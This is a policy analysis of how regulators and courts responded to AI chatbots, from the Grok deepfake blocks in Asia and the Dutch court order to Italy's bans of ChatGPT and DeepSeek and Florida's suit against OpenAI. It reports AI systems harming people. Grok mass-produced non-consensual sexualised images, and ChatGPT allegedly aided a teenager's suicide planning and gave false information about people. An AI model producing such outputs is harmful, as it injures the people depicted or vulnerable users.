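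The New York Times separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified images with women in them, another judged whether those images were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder, the analysis found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with roughly 270,000 a day in CCDH's estimate, which also covers men and children. The two estimates are close enough for any decision a regulator had to make.

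xAI had few people to prevent this. Vergnolle cites reports, based on internal documents, that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

### Turkey's order against individual posts

In July 2025, Grok answered some users in Turkey with vulgar insults to President Erdoğan, to the country's founder Atatürk and to religious values. A court in Ankara ordered particular posts blocked, but people in Turkey could still use the chatbot. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish specialist in internet law, said the order covered about 50 posts.

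A court can list 50 posts, but at the rate CCDH reported for early January 2026, Grok made 50 sexualised images about every 16 seconds, too fast for anyone to deal with them one by one. The Turkish approach of listing posts also works only after publication. That helps somewhat when a post insults a politician, who has other ways to answer, but much less when a schoolgirl's classmates have already saved the picture of her.

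Turkey's order is much narrower than Indonesia's block, but unlike that block, which passes easily, it might fail the first step of the proportionality test, which requires a legitimate aim. Turkey treats insulting the president as a crime, but many courts elsewhere would not accept protecting a head of state from insults as a legitimate aim.

### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

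Indonesia became the first country to block Grok when its communications ministry cut off access on 10 January 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. A few days earlier, it had warned that Grok and X could both be blocked. An official said that manipulating or sharing photographs without consent could violate people's privacy and image rights and cause them psychological, social and reputational harm (Michigan Public, 2026).

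Malaysia followed on the Sunday, and its regulator left the clearest record of the three. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026). The commission demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene material sent over networks. X's replies, on 7 and 9 January, relied mainly on users reporting bad images.

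The commission found X's reliance on user reporting inadequate because it did not address the risks in the "design and operation of the AI tool", as quoted in TechNode Global. The objection is strong. Users can report an image only after Grok has made it and somebody has seen it, and reporting does not change the image generator, so the next user can ask for another. Reporting is a sensible addition to a filter, but X was offering it more or less as a replacement.

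The commission described its restriction as temporary, preventive and proportionate, and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place. The block came only eight days after the first notice, but Malaysia had asked in writing for a milder measure, received a written answer and explained why the answer fell short. The US Commerce Department published nothing comparable when it acted against Fable 5 five months later.

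In the Philippines, the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC) asked for a block to protect women and minors, and the telecommunications regulator imposed it within 24 hours, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026). When the block began on 16 January, X had already announced that it was stopping the @grok account from undressing people in images, so the government had to justify the block by what that fix had missed. According to the CICC, xAI then got in touch. The block therefore seems to have started negotiations in the Philippines, whereas Malaysia imposed its block after negotiations had failed.

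### xAI's fixes and the first tests

xAI changed Grok in stages. It later told the Amsterdam court that on about 4 January it had strengthened the filters that reject requests for sexual images of minors. On about 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. The paywall reduced the number of people who could make such images and made anonymous use harder, but a subscriber could still undress a stranger.

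The first measure aimed at the edits themselves came on 14 January, when X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI also said it would restrict some image features by location, depending on local law, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. The company's lawyers said that by 20 January similar limits applied worldwide to Grok inside X and to the chatbot on its website.

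Journalists found gaps almost at once. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had been able to post the videos on X with no sign of moderation. About a week later Engadget wrote that the standalone app reportedly still undressed real people in images. The same model ran in several services, and a fix to the @grok account did not apply to the others.

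### The assurances that ended the blocks

The Philippines restored access to Grok after five days, Malaysia after twelve days, on 23 January, and Indonesia after about three weeks, on 1 February. All three governments relied heavily on what the company told them.

xAI's pledge to the Philippines is the least clear. The CICC said that xAI would disable the image and content manipulation features that could be used for deepfakes and would exclude pornography entirely. The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes a CICC statement that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". xAI's own public statement was far narrower, covering edits of real people in revealing clothing. Letting a user change the sky in a holiday photograph would break the promise as the CICC described it, but not as xAI worded it.

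It is also unclear how much the Philippine authorities checked before lifting the block. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the block ended after a technical assessment by several agencies. But when the CICC announced that access would return, it still expected to meet xAI to settle the terms and timeline.

Malaysia's commission met the company, and X confirmed that it had put the necessary safeguards in place. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reports that the commission then withdrew the restriction based on these "initial confirmations", and that monitoring would continue. The commission had earlier rejected two written replies because they did not deal with the design of the tool, so it might have been expected to say which design changes had satisfied it or to report a test of its own.

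Indonesia obtained a written commitment from X Corp covering stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The ministry called Grok's return conditional and said it would use the commitment as a basis for evaluation, as Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported. This is the easiest of the three arrangements to enforce, because officials can hold the company to a document. However, the reported terms are general and do not state how reliably Grok must refuse a forbidden request.

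Continued monitoring could make up for a light initial check if someone keeps testing. In March the Dutch foundation Offlimits still got Grok to digitally undress a real man. xAI said its safeguards applied globally, so the same request would probably have worked in Jakarta, five weeks after the ministry restored access.

### India, the UK and the European Union

India's government was among the first to act. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images made with Grok, and warned that X could lose its immunity from liability for what its users post. About a week later, Indian officials said X had admitted mistakes, blocked some 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Those numbers are very small next to CCDH's estimate of three million images, although that estimate is worldwide and many of the images were lawful. The ministry's threat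 had one clear advantage over a block, because carrying it out would have penalized X first and let people keep using Grok for other things.

The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its fix, Ofcom welcomed it but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

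Ofcom could investigate how sexual images spread on X but not how the standalone Grok service made illegal ones. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. Pornography is an exception, but the Act requires only age checks for it. The UK's data protection authority, whose remit includes Grok's development and safeguards, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's update.

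In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It described the bar as high and said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression. This power is also poorly suited to the harm from Grok. Ofcom was investigating X, so a blocking order would have cut British users off from a whole social network because of one image tool inside it. The three Asian governments blocked Grok but left X available.

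The British case has moved slowly. In February Ofcom said its researchers would test X and Grok on X with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It dropped the questions about children's access to pornography after X fixed a gap in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law.

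The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026).

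The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between the companies, Vergnolle concluded that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X or a related system. Leaving Grok out could have been defensible if it had been a separate service outside the scope of the reports.

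Vergnolle's larger worry is that if the Commission cannot enforce the law on child abuse images, which almost everyone agrees are illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules, such as the EU's ban on "nudification" tools that took effect the same week, will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. The delay does not prove that the Commission should have blocked Grok, since an investigation does not affect lawful users and a court may overturn a rushed decision. But an open investigation does not oblige a company to change anything, so the Commission had a milder alternative to blocking only if it was ready to impose one.

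### A Dutch order against one function

Offlimits, which campaigns against online sexual abuse, wrote to X and xAI on 4 February demanding that they stop generating and distributing child pornography and images that undress people without their consent. It received no answer at first and went to court on 19 February. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March in summary proceedings, where a judge can grant urgent orders without a full trial.

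Both sides told the judge that they wanted to stop such images, but they disagreed about whether xAI's safeguards worked. On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted them. On 9 March Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got back a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he consented. Offlimits also generated pictures of a girl it described as about 14, one of them clearly sexualised though without explicit nudity. She was fictional and her age was uncertain, so the judge left open whether the picture was illegal.

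The companies replied that they had repeated the prompts and that Grok inside X refused them. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the companies' lawyers contradicted themselves by saying both that Grok could not produce child abuse images and that no one can technically guarantee full compliance. They had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, since the law forbids it, so they had no direct evidence that Grok could not produce such images. The measures they listed covered Grok inside X and on the website but apparently not the standalone app.

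The companies chose to claim that failure was impossible, and a few successful prompts could refute that. A few prompts are not enough to measure how often a filter fails, so Offlimits would have had a harder case if xAI had instead argued that Grok refused 99% of such requests and published the tests.

xAI also argued that users make the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what the tool can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the harm, whether or not it shares liability with the user. For real people the judge relied on EU data protection law, because Grok was processing their personal data without consent. Fictional children have no personal data, so for those images the judge relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts.

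The resulting order prohibits xAI from using a function that undresses people living in the Netherlands to generate or distribute sexual images of them without their express consent. It also prohibits xAI from producing child pornography in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform for as long as Grok breaches the order. Each of the three companies in the case faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The removal of Grok from X is therefore a sanction for failing to control one function, and xAI can end it by complying.

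On paper, the order is much milder than Malaysia's block because text chat can continue. But it makes no allowance for residual harm, so a filter that stops nearly every forbidden edit could still leave xAI in breach. xAI said that a perfect filter is impossible, so the only completely safe way to comply may be to stop Grok from editing photographs of people at all. The cap on penalties weakens the pressure to comply, because a company that ignored the order would stop accruing them after 100 days.

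The order also applies outside the Netherlands. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for Offlimits, said in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the companies must stop offering the undressing of Dutch people to users anywhere in the world. For real people, the order depends on where the victim lives, not where the user is. The judge was more cautious about images of fictional children and declined to rule on how the American company X Corp. distributes them outside the Netherlands.

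### Whether removing the image function would have been enough

xAI could evidently separate image generation from the rest of Grok. It took the function away from non-paying users on about 9 January while leaving them the text chat, and days later it said it could restrict image features by country.

Switching off image generation in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines would have protected people there about as well as blocking Grok did, because its text answers cannot undress anyone. Either measure stops local users from making new images unless they disguise their location, and neither removes the images already on X. A national block also does not stop someone in another country from using Grok to undress a woman in Jakarta and posting the result on X, where her neighbours can see it. xAI would have protected her better by removing image generation worldwide than her government did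 by blocking the whole chatbot. An order like the Dutch one, which protects victims in the country wherever the user is, covers that gap at least on paper.

Removing only the image tool would also have taken much less away from users. Indonesians lost Grok's text answers for three weeks because of what its image tool did. They would still have lost harmless pictures, but CCDH estimated that these were only about a third of the pictures Grok was posting on X.

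xAI chose an even milder measure, a filter on sexual edits. A photograph does not show consent, so a filter may be unable to tell whether a woman is trying on swimwear in her own picture or a stranger is undressing her. A very strict filter that refuses both requests is reasonable here, because the woman loses very little, far less than someone wrongly refused an answer about medicine or computer security. The tests in January and March suggest that xAI's filter was not strict enough or did not cover every service. The company should have switched off the editing of photographs of people until the filter was fixed.

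Only xAI can switch off a function inside Grok. An internet provider can see that a customer is connecting to Grok's website, but the traffic is encrypted, so the provider cannot stop the pictures while letting homework questions through. A government facing an uncooperative foreign company may therefore have to choose between blocking all of Grok and doing nothing, at least for a few days. Malaysia was close to that position after two notices and two poor replies, and its block was a defensible way to force a change. The block would have been easier to defend if Malaysia had told xAI to turn off image editing by a fixed date and blocked Grok only if the company refused. The Philippine block is harder to defend because xAI was already making changes and agreed to more within days.

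It is hard to say how much the blocks influenced X. The company announced its main fix four days after Indonesia acted, but India's ultimatum, Ofcom's investigation and a worldwide outcry came within the same two weeks. The Amsterdam judge attributed xAI's January measures to the outcry.

Legislators can also ban the function itself, so that regulators don't have to improvise with a block. Minnesota became the first US state to ban AI-generated fake nudes. xAI tried to overturn the ban but failed in September 2026, according to Drimble's *Rechter VS handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden ondanks verzet Musk* (2026).

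## ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek: bans under data protection law

xAI could have stopped most of the harm from Grok by switching off one function. Italy's case against ChatGPT in March 2023 offered no such switch, because the main complaint was about what OpenAI had done before anyone typed a question. The company had trained its models on text from the web, including text about people who had never used a chatbot and had no idea that OpenAI was using it.

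Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. This can be the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's rights do not outweigh. The company must also tell people how it uses their data. If it fails to do either, it breaks the law even if every answer its chatbot gives is harmless.

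An output filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating somebody's home address does not give OpenAI a legal basis for having collected it. As with Grok, a national block applied only within the country. While ChatGPT was offline in Italy, OpenAI kept running models trained on Italians' data for users elsewhere. Undoing the training would have required deleting or retraining the models, which the Italian authority never ordered.

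### The order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

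The bug started the inquiry, but the order of 30 March had four broader grounds. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it appeared to have no legal basis for using the data in training. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, as the authority's tests confirmed, according to the press release reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). OpenAI intended the service for people over 13 but did not check ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. Filters might have reduced the false statements and unsuitable answers, but they could not have fixed the lack of notice or of a legal basis.

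The Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and to report within 20 days on what it had done. The order did not require OpenAI to shut ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy and said it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The authority's president signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, objected within days that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). The timing supports this objection, since the Garante sent OpenAI its first request for information on 4 April, five days after the ban. The GDPR also lets an authority order a company to change its practices by a set date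 while the service keeps running, and the Garante used that power on 11 April.

The best defence of the ban is that OpenAI was processing more data unlawfully with every conversation. In its 2024 decision, the Garante wrote that its urgent order ended the breaches immediately. The continuing breaches justified acting quickly, but an order with a two-week deadline would also have been quick.

### Nine conditions for a return

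The Garante's board met OpenAI's leadership by video on 5 April. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, and set two more with later deadlines.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | What this changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | Published a privacy policy that covers training | Notice |
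| 2. Let non-users object to this use | Offered a web form and an email address | Procedure, and perhaps later training data |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction is impossible | Accepted requests while it researched how to make corrections | Some answers |
| 4. Show the notice before registration | Added links to the home, log-in and sign-up pages | Notice |
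| 5. Stop using contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest | Legal justification |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | Provided an opt-out form | Setting, and later training data |
| 7. Add an age gate | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age | Registration |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start them by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company | Registration |
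| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers | Public information |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned that day. The Garante explained that the company had given people more information and accessible ways to use their rights, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante accepted less than it had asked for on condition 7, which called for an age gate that kept out minors. OpenAI turned away anyone who entered an age under 13, but let teenagers through if they confirmed that a parent had agreed.

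None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model, and the opt-outs could affect only the data used in later training. Condition 3 came closest to changing the model itself. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it met this condition by correcting errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). Where that failed, it kept the affected person's information out of the answers altogether, which is very close to an output filter. A person about whom ChatGPT made false statements could therefore get them suppressed, but not necessarily corrected.

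Accuracy was one of the Garante's four original grounds for banning ChatGPT. In November 2024, eighteen months after the service returned to Italy, the Garante still considered the problem far from solved. The problem probably never required a ban, since the authority tolerated it for so long. The other three grounds led to notices, forms, a new legal justification and age checks, all of which OpenAI could have introduced while the service was running.

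The ban put OpenAI under pressure, and the company met seven conditions in 17 days. It was less careful with the media campaign, which was due after the service had returned. Condition 9 required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, but it did not, and the authority rejected the campaign as too small and too short. Still, OpenAI did not ignore the authority once the ban was over, since it then submitted its age-check plan on time.

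### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in its decision of 2 November 2024, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the failures on legal basis, information and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the breach to the Irish authority and assumed it would pass the report on. The remaining €5.68 million was for the inadequate media campaign.

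The campaign thus cost OpenAI nearly eighteen times as much as the unreported breach. The difference makes sense because the campaign was a condition for lifting the ban, and an authority that ends a ban in return for promises has to be able to punish a broken one. The governments that unblocked Grok in early 2026 had much vaguer promises to enforce.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It had suspended the fine a year earlier, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

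When a company has an establishment in an EU country, the GDPR assigns its cross-border cases to that country's data protection authority. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it sent Ireland only the continuing one, the inaccurate answers. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, an open case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been issued. The Garante issued its decision nearly nine months after the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary, which was too late. Other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

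The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The judgment annulled the fine that followed nineteen months of investigation but left the 2023 emergency ban untouched, since OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at the time of the ban and any national authority could act. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) points out that a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures against a company that answers to another country's regulator. The GDPR limits these measures to three months. An authority outside Ireland that worries about a chatbot run from Dublin can therefore act alone in an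 emergency but must leave ordinary penalties to the Irish regulator, so it has a reason to treat its concerns as emergencies.

### Replika

The Garante had already used the same emergency power on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the American company that makes Replika, a companion chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. The authority objected that Replika had no age check and gave sexual replies unsuitable for children. It also saw a risk to emotionally fragile adults. The Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, because children cannot make such contracts under Italian law.

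A filter could do more here than in the ChatGPT case, because much of the harm was in the replies. In the same month, Luka restricted erotic role-play for users everywhere, though it is unclear whether the Italian order was the reason. Many adult users protested that their companion had become cold overnight, and in March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. For those adults, the blocked conversations were false positives that a working age check would have avoided.

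The Garante suspended its order in June 2023 on conditions that included age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that at the time of the ban the company had no legal basis, no adequate privacy notice and no age check. It also found that the age check Luka had since introduced was deficient. Protecting children had been a main reason for the original ban, but this time the Garante ordered Luka to make the service comply with the law and did not ban it again. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

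### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they used it in training, and gave them 20 days to answer. The companies replied two days later that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a press release issued the same day, the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced that it had ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

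The companies also said they had withdrawn the app from the app stores, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but people in Italy could still reach the website, although DeepSeek was restricting new registrations after a cyberattack. The GDPR covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante had good grounds to claim jurisdiction. The Garante counted the failure to cooperate as a breach in itself, and the English-only privacy policy as another, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The ban was to last until the companies had clarified and fixed the problems.

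The effect of such an order depends on whether the company obeys it. OpenAI obeyed and blocked Italian users itself. DeepSeek had just told the Garante that the regulator had no authority over it, and a foreign website stays available in Italy unless its owner closes it or Italian internet providers block it. Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, later investigated what DeepSeek's chatbot told users in Italy, so the company evidently still had users there.

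That investigation concerned hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. DeepSeek responded to it quite differently, by proposing commitments. A Milan law firm submitted them in September 2025, and they form the annex to the AGCM's *PS12942* (2025). The AGCM accepted them on 16 December and closed the case, according to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Reuters reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek had agreed to display a permanent warning in the chatbot and invest in technology to reduce hallucinations. A warning is easy to add, whereas honest answers to the Garante's questions about where DeepSeek kept its data and how it trained its models might have had much more serious consequences for the company.

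In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated on data protection too. It appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched. Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, then recommended a pause, and DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The pause was more a limit on growth than a ban, and it caused little collateral blocking.

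In April the commission announced it had found that DeepSeek sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It stopped doing so on 10 April, and the commission told it to have the prompts already sent destroyed. DeepSeek also published a privacy policy in Korean, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they were suspended.

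### What cooperation changed

The Korean commission had established that DeepSeek sent private conversations to an outside company. The Garante knew of nothing so concrete when it banned DeepSeek, yet Korea used the milder measure. The chatbot and the company were the same in both countries, but the company behaved differently towards the two regulators.

An authority can reasonably consider a company's cooperation when deciding whether a ban is necessary. An order to repair a fault protects people only if the company carries it out, and a company that denies the authority's jurisdiction has effectively said it will not. Korea could leave existing users connected because DeepSeek was answering questions and changing the app. But cooperation is not evidence of how serious the original fault was. If authorities gave it too much weight, a company with good lawyers could win leniency for a serious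 breach, while a small one that honestly disputed whether the law applied could lose its whole service. DeepSeek's argument was weak, but companies are entitled to make such arguments, and the Garante might have responded with a warning and a short deadline.

The Garante banned ChatGPT without first asking OpenAI for anything, so OpenAI's cooperation could not have prevented the ban, though it did shorten it. The Garante treated DeepSeek more fairly in this respect, because it questioned the company before imposing a ban.

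### What the Italian ban cost

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tried to measure what Italy lost during the ban in April 2023. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in other European countries where ChatGPT was still available. They then compared how output changed in Italy after the ban with how it changed elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

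Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The loss was roughly one working day per programmer over the four-week ban. The study also compared Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, in Italy and in a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Interest in tools for getting round blocks rose significantly in Italy. According to the study, this suggests that programmers lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on as before.

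If this is right, the quick recovery is poor evidence that the ban was harmless. Output recovered partly because the ban stopped working on these users, so it did little harm and gave little protection.

The size of the drop is doubtful. If losing ChatGPT halved output, about half of that output must have depended on a tool that was four months old. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The result covers only two days in one country, so an unusual Monday in Italy could have distorted it.

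*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, does not repeat the finding of a general slump. It measures the daily quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had been accepting poor suggestions from ChatGPT and then spending time repairing them. The paper lists Claude and Google's Bard among the alternatives that remained available, but Google had so far released Bard only in the United States and Britain, so Italians had less choice than the list suggests.

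Together, the two papers suggest that the ban briefly disrupted some programmers' work, but it is unclear whether it raised or lowered their output on average. Neither paper measures what translators, students or small businesses lost.

The results also date from 2023. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users of ChatGPT in Italy that March, about 3% of the population, and most had been using it for only weeks or months. Many more people now rely on such tools, and a company that has built a model into its products cannot restore them by having an employee install software to get round a block. But users also have many more chatbots to switch to, so the loss from banning one might still be brief.

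## ChatGPT and minors: Florida's request for a court order

When ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, a child could get past its age check by typing a false date of birth. Weak age checks are also part of a much larger case in Florida, where the attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 28 September he asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could ban ChatGPT by itself, but Uthmeier has to persuade a judge, and American free speech law makes judges wary of closing an outlet because of some of what it has published.

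### The suit and the motion

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The Attorney General asks for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and permanent orders barring misleading safety claims and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent.

The case spent part of the summer in federal court because the complaint relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Florida argues that breaking the federal rule is an unfair practice under state law, and it deliberately avoided suing under COPPA itself. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state claims of this kind, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State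 Court* (2026). OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides particular claims.

The motion followed within three weeks. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes the orders that Florida wants while the case continues.

| Order requested | Harm it addresses | What lawful users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent safeguards | Intrusions by AI agents, and faults in later models | Newer models, until someone approves the safeguards |
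| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Dangerous conversations and dependence | All use by teenagers, and some use by adults who fail an age check |
| No data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards | Loss of privacy | Very little |
| No misleading claims about safety, reliability or accuracy | Misplaced trust | Nothing |
| Limits on first-person language and on prolonging conversations | Emotional attachment | The chatbot's conversational manner |

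The first two orders are by far the broadest, and Florida did not expressly ask for either in its June complaint. A temporary order is supposed to protect the parties until trial, so OpenAI can fairly object that Florida should not get temporary relief of a kind it has not asked for permanently. Florida can point to the complaint's general request to end the nuisance.

In the motion, Florida describes the case as a rare one in which the defendants have endorsed the injunction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models when Uthmeier filed the motion, Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The pause ended on 1 October, three days after the filing, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the pause made an order unnecessary, and Florida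 could reply that a pause doesn't bind a company that can end it whenever it likes.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that the company wants state policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The second point carries some weight against a halt to new models, since OpenAI's competitors would carry on, but much less against an order about OpenAI's own age checks or advertising. As of 18 November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as "under deliberation" and showed no event after the motion.

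### Harm to users and break-ins by agents

Most of the complaint concerns ChatGPT's conversations with users. It describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. The complaint also alleges that the student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how his handgun worked.

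These two cases raise different problems for a filter. Anyone might ask when a student union is busy, so a filter could detect the danger only from the whole conversation. In the Raine case the danger was explicit. OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but it admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which vulnerable teenagers are especially likely to have.

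The complaint's evidence on minors varies in quality. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that estimated Grok's output, posed as teenagers and got detailed plans from ChatGPT for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. The group classed 53% of 1,200 replies as harmful, but it had chosen prompts likely to draw harmful answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager gets one. Other studies in the complaint cover chatbots in general, or companion apps built for emotional attachment, so they cannot establish how dangerous ChatGPT is.

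Florida also alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, that the free version has no age check, and that parents see nothing unless they and the child link their accounts. In January 2026, before Florida sued, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use the service, which gives some indication of age but not proof. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) notes that OpenAI also launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for minors, in August. The judge will need evidence about that service, which did not exist when Florida sued.

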